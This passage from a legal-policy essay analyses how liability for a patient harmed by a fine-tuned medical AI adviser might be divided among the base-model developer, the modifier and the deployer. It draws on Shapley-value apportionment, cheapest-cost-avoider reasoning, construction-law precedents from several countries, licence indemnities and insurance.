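Tsalidis's model bill also imposes joint and several liability, and extends it to deployers. Each developer, distributor or deployer of a defective frontier model is liable for the whole harm if its conduct was a proximate cause. Cedar would therefore be worse off than under the Directive. When dividing the loss among the defendants, a court would consider how far each contributed to the harm and to the defect, what each could find out about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm.

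### Two ways to calculate the shares

Courts usually use their judgment to set each party's share, considering both causation and blame. An expert can help with causation if the harm rates are known. In the earlier comparison, Alder's model gave 2 dangerous answers in 10,000 and Birch's version gave 60. Birch's modification alone gives none, because changes to a model's weights do nothing without the model.

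An incremental rule charges each company for the harm it added when it joined. Alder came first and added 2, and Birch added the other 58. If only these two shared the €1,000,000, Alder would pay €33,333 and Birch €966,667.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, averages each party's added harm over every possible order of joining. If Alder joins first, it adds 2 and Birch adds 58. If Birch joins first, it adds nothing and Alder adds all 60. The averages are:

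$$\text{Alder} = \frac{2 + 60}{2} = 31 \qquad \text{Birch} = \frac{58 + 0}{2} = 29$$

Alder would now pay €516,667 and Birch €483,333. The evidence hasn't changed, but Alder's bill is more than 15 times as large.

The incremental rule assumes that the order of events matters morally. Birch accepted Alder's model as it was, so Birch is liable for everything that changed afterwards. This is sensible if the base model was ordinary and Birch trained it badly, but too lenient on Alder if the model was unusually fragile and Alder kept quiet about it.

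The Shapley value assumes that the order of contributions is irrelevant and that both parties are equally responsible for harm that required both contributions. But any fine-tune is useless without a base model, so Birch's figure of zero does not reflect Birch's conduct. Suppose Birch had deliberately trained the adviser to poison people, and the rate had risen to 600 in 10,000. The Shapley value would assign 301 to Alder and 299 to Birch. A court should not make Alder pay about half the cost of Birch's sabotage just because Birch needed a base model to carry it out.

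A better comparison replaces Alder's model with an ordinary competitor instead of with nothing. Suppose the competitor gives 1 dangerous answer in 10,000 before fine-tuning on Birch's records and 4 after. Using Alder's model instead adds 1 before fine-tuning and 56 after, an average of 28.5. Birch's fine-tuning adds an average of 30.5 across the two models, and the remaining 1 is the competitor's error rate before fine-tuning. If the competitor instead gives 55 after the same training, Alder's average falls to 3 and Birch's rises to 56. The calculation now depends on whether Alder's model was unusually fragile, which is the companies' main dispute. They would also argue about which competitor counts as ordinary.

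The calculation gets harder with more contributors because each added contribution doubles the number of combinations whose harm rates are needed, from eight for three contributions to 1,024 for ten. Some combinations may not exist in any useful form, such as the fifth fine-tune in a chain without the four before it.

None of these figures measures fault. Hacker and Holweg argue that a model's output depends on both the developer and the customiser, and that the customiser's influence grows the more it changes. They conclude that the developer should generally not be responsible for risks that arise only from a particular use, unless it failed, for example, to give adequate instructions or warn of known limits. A court could start from the expert's figures and then adjust them for fault. If Birch had ignored a letter about the flaw, its share should rise even though the harm rates stay the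 same.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists often ask instead which party's liability would prevent the most harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this idea famous in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), and lawyers now call that party the cheapest cost avoider.

Which company can find a flaw in a model most cheaply depends on the flaw. Suppose 200 companies fine-tune Alder's model, and each would have to spend €20,000 to find out how easily fine-tuning weakens its refusals. Together they would spend €4 million, while Alder could run one thorough study for €300,000 and publish it. But Birch can test kidney doses for €50,000, while Alder would have to run similar tests for every profession that might use its model. Only Cedar can cheaply check whether its own drug database is out of date.

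Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, support a division of this kind. Modifiers may know too little about how the base model was built to notice that they have damaged its safeguards, and the original developer can't predict every modification. Modifiers also range from individuals to multinationals, and one hosting site reportedly held more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. Since original developers are generally better funded, Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will have to require them to reduce the risks of later modification. They are less sure about regulating modifiers directly, but think it may also be warranted where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Their argument concerns regulation, but it applies to liability too, because the threat of a lawsuit does little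 to deter modifiers who can't pay damages.

If Alder and Birch could bargain easily, the legal rule would matter less. Birch could pay Alder €300,000 for the study, or Alder could charge less to modifiers that test carefully. Developers usually release open weights without negotiating or charging a price, so the loss tends to stay with the party the law assigns it to.

Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari have modelled what happens when the two sides do bargain. In *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), a general developer and a specialist agree how to divide the revenue before either invests in the model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) adds a minimum safety standard. A weak standard imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe, roughly because the general developer can do less safety work if it knows that the law will make the specialist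 reach the minimum anyway. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance.

These mathematical models use no data from real negotiations, and a company that gives its weights away has no revenue to divide with Birch. The models still give a reason to doubt that a modifier bearing all the liability would do the safety work the developer would otherwise have done.

Insolvency also weakens deterrence. If Birch has assets of €50,000, a possible claim for €1,000,000 deters it no more than one for €50,000. Joint liability gives Alder a reason to guard against this. If Alder fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, it can refuse risky customers or ask them for proof of insurance. It can't do that with people who download the weights, so joint liability would push it to test models better before release, or not to publish the weights at all.

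### Proportionate liability in Australia and New Zealand

Construction law has used both rules. In *Pafburn Pty Ltd & Another v The Owners* (High Court of Australia, 2024), the owners' association of a block of flats in New South Wales sued the developer and the main builder over defects. Both argued that other people had contributed, so each owed only its own share under the state's proportionate liability law.

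The court ruled against them, by four judges to three according to Kerin Benson Lawyers. A 2020 statute requires anyone carrying out construction work to take reasonable care to avoid economic loss from defects. Under this duty, a developer or builder is liable for a subcontractor's carelessness as if it were its own, even if it chose the subcontractor carefully, so it cannot deduct the subcontractor's share from the damages it owes.

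The developer and builder must now bring their own claims for contribution. Stevenson, Clohesy and Knight note in *Pafburn Pty Limited v The Owners* that the court did not decide whether subcontractors and construction professionals can still rely on proportionate liability. They advise those defendants to plead it and also to claim contribution, in case that defence fails.

*Pafburn* supports making Birch liable for the whole adviser. If Birch had hired a contractor to clean its pharmacy records, it shouldn't be able to make the patient recover part of the damages from the contractor. The reasoning doesn't make Alder liable for what Birch did, because Alder never entrusted any work to Birch.

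New Zealand's government, by contrast, wants to move away from joint liability. The explanatory note to the New Zealand Parliament's *Building Amendment Bill* says joint liability has put a disproportionate burden on solvent parties, particularly local councils, which approve building work. A council that made a minor mistake can end up paying the share of a builder that has gone out of business. According to the note, this has made councils overcautious and construction slower and more expensive.

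The bill would limit each defendant's liability to its own share of the loss, even if another wrongdoer is insolvent or no longer exists. In its example, a builder, an architect and a building authority are equally responsible for a loss of $1 million, and the builder is being wound up. The owner could recover only a third from each of the other two, or about $667,000 in total. The bill would also abolish contribution claims between defendants in these cases, since none would pay more than its share.

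To fill the gap, it requires a warranty for most new homes and larger renovations worth at least $100,000, covering structural defects for ten years and other defects for at least one. Architects, engineers and other designers would need professional insurance. But the government could suspend these requirements for up to two years at a time if cover became scarce or too expensive. Homeowners could then lose the insurance just when builders are most likely to fail, and they would still have no right to collect the missing share from anyone else.

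The bill is not yet a reliable precedent. MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill introduced to support faster, fairer building system* records that the bill had its first reading on 2 July 2026 and then went to a select committee for industry and public comment. On 27 November, Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reported that the prime minister would need a centrist party's support to stay in office, so the bill's prospects are uncertain.

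The New Zealand Parliament's bill also excludes personal injury claims like the patient's, and the country has a public scheme that compensates accident victims without proof of fault. The proportionate liability law in New South Wales excludes personal injury as well. Neither therefore gives much support for awarding Cedar's patient only €600,000. They are more relevant if Cedar sues over the cost of replacing the adviser, since a company can investigate its suppliers and buy insurance.

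### Contribution after URS v BDW

Joint liability is fair to the company that pays only if it can recover the others' shares. The most useful recent decision on when it can is the UK Supreme Court's *URS Corporation Ltd (Appellant) v BDW Trading Ltd (Respondent)* (2025). BDW, a housing developer, had repaired blocks it no longer owned and wanted URS, its structural engineers, to contribute to the cost. URS objected that no homeowner had ever sued BDW or settled with it.

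The UK Supreme Court held that a right to contribution arises once someone has suffered damage for which both companies are liable and one of them has paid compensation, agreed to pay it or been ordered to pay it. Repairs count as payment. The court also worried that a narrower approach to BDW's claims would penalise property developers that find and fix dangerous defects without waiting to be sued. It left for trial whether BDW had acted reasonably in making the repairs.

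By the same reasoning, Birch could compensate the patient promptly and then claim Alder's share under English law. It probably could not claim contribution for the cost of fixing the adviser before anyone was harmed, because a future patient has not yet suffered a loss, whereas the owner of a structurally dangerous flat has. This limit is unfortunate, because the law should encourage early fixes most.

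Contribution can also undermine the time limits. Suppose Birch is solvent after all, and the patient sues it in early 2038, a year after the right to sue Alder ended. Article 17 ends the injured person's right to compensation but does not mention claims between companies. Article 14 leaves those to national law, which would therefore decide whether Birch, having paid the patient, could recover Alder's half. New Zealand's existing contribution statute covers anyone who would have been liable "if sued in time". Under wording like that, Alder would have to pay even after its ten years had ended. Without it, Birch could bear the whole loss because of when the patient happened to sue. Leaving Birch with the whole loss seems worse, though a separate, short deadline for contribution claims would give Alder some certainty.

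### France's two insurance policies

In France, a building owner's compensation depends much less on who is to blame or who is still in business. A 1978 law requires builders to insure their ten-year liability for serious defects. Anyone who commissions building work must also buy a separate policy that pays to repair such defects before a court has decided who caused them.

An owner who finds a serious crack claims on the second policy. The insurer generally has 60 days to say whether the policy covers the damage and 90 days to make an offer. After paying, it tries to recover the money from the builders and their insurers, so the owner does not have to wait while they dispute their shares.

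The system has gaps because some owners and builders do not buy the policies and insurers can fail. CBL, a New Zealand company heavily involved in insuring French construction, collapsed in 2018.

Under a similar policy for medical AI, the insurer would pay the patient first, and Alder, Birch and Cedar would settle their shares later. The Directive already allows an insurer that has paid an injured person to take over that person's claim. Cedar would be the natural buyer of the policy, because it knows how many patients use the adviser and can include the premium in its costs. Alder doesn't know how many people use its model or what they use it for.

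### Disclaimers and indemnities in licences

Developers of open-weight models usually license them "as is" and disclaim liability. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under one such standard licence, Apache 2.0. Meta's licence for Llama 3 also includes an indemnity, which requires users to cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over their use of the model.

Such terms don't bind the patient, who never agreed to them, and Article 15 of the Directive would prevent Alder from relying on them anyway. But they can change what Alder and Birch owe each other. If Alder's disclaimer is valid and Birch pays the patient, Birch may be unable to recover Alder's half. Birch could argue that the Apache wording excludes only "damages" owed to the user, not contribution claims. National courts may also refuse to enforce a disclaimer of liability for deliberate or grossly careless conduct.

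An indemnity from Birch would let Alder recover everything it had paid, but only if Birch had the money. In the running example Birch is insolvent, so the indemnity is worthless. Alder's licence also does not bind Cedar, which got the adviser from Birch and may never have seen the licence, so if the patient sued Cedar, Cedar could still claim contribution from Alder. Small modifiers are the most likely to accept such terms without reading them and the least able to honour them.

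The model bill would void any clause that requires someone else in the supply chain to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill. Tsalidis justifies this by saying that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to companies with little ability to test the underlying model. Ordinary insurance should remain valid, since an insurer is not part of the supply chain. Alder could also still promise to indemnify Birch, unless Birch itself counted as a frontier developer. That is possible, because the bill's definition includes anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" such a model. If Birch did count, the ban would stop Alder from taking on a risk it was willing to bear.

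Contracts can divide losses sensibly when both sides have some bargaining power. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball imagines AI systems negotiating a contract for each commercial use, with harsher terms for a hospital than for a florist. In return for taking part, AI companies would be protected from tort claims. Cloud computing companies already indemnify customers for low-risk uses.

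This could work well between Alder and Birch if they dealt with each other directly. It is less convincing for the patient, who would lose the right to sue because of a contract between other parties. Hyperdimensional suggests that the contracts could include compensation for third parties and that lawmakers could set minimum terms. Both would have to be compulsory, and someone would have to guarantee payment, before it would be safe to remove the patient's right to sue. People who download a model for free would need a separate arrangement because they may never negotiate with its developer.

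### Modifiers that nobody can find

Birch might have built its adviser on a version of Alder's model that an anonymous account had already altered. If the account belonged to a hobbyist, whom the Directive does not cover, that person's share of the loss would matter only to Birch, which chose to build on a file from someone it could not identify.

If the anonymous supplier was running a business, the Directive can make some other parties liable. For manufacturers outside the EU, the importer and the authorised representative are liable too. If the injured person cannot identify any responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces that connect consumers with traders. It is unclear whether a site that hosts model weights for free download is a distributor,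 a marketplace or neither. A site that might be liable would have a good reason to check who its commercial uploaders are.

Under proportionate liability, each defendant benefits from blaming someone who isn't in court to respond. If Alder and Cedar persuaded the judge that a vanished modifier was responsible for 60% of the loss instead of 40%, the patient's compensation would fall from €600,000 to €400,000. Under joint liability, the patient would still be compensated in full, and the defendants would gain nothing by exaggerating the missing party's role.

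Where nobody can pay, Article 8(5) of the European Union's Directive lets member states use or create compensation schemes for particular sectors, preferably without public money. A levy on commercial medical AI could fund one, but careful companies would then subsidize careless ones unless the levy varied with each company's record. The Directive does not require any country to set up a scheme, so the patient may have none to claim from.

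### Whether insurers cover harm from AI

Existing policies may cover some of the loss. Cedar's malpractice insurance might pay for a doctor's careless reliance on the adviser, and Birch might have product liability cover. But older policies often do not mention AI, which can lead to disputes, and some insurers have begun to exclude it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Other insurers sell specific cover, including Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018.

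Shared base models make this risk hard to insure. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance of a serious claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about ten and will almost never see more than 20. If all the clinics use AI advisers built on the same base model, one hidden flaw could produce a 1% chance of 1,000 claims at once. The average is still ten, but the insurer must hold enough capital to cover all 1,000 claims or limit what it will pay.

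Insurance may also lapse before a patient makes a claim. Many professional policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, whatever the date of the mistake. If Birch closes in 2033 and stops paying premiums, its policy from 2029 may be useless to a patient injured in 2034. Birch would have needed run-off cover, which continues after a business closes. To make the ten-year liability period effective for small modifiers, a legislature could require them to buy this cover before they sell a medical product.

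Compulsory insurance would also give insurers a reason to ask for test results and records of the base model. But it could keep small companies out of the market if no insurer offered affordable cover. The Commission must evaluate the Directive, including the availability of product liability insurance, by December 2030. That deadline is four years before the patient's injury, but after Birch has released the adviser.
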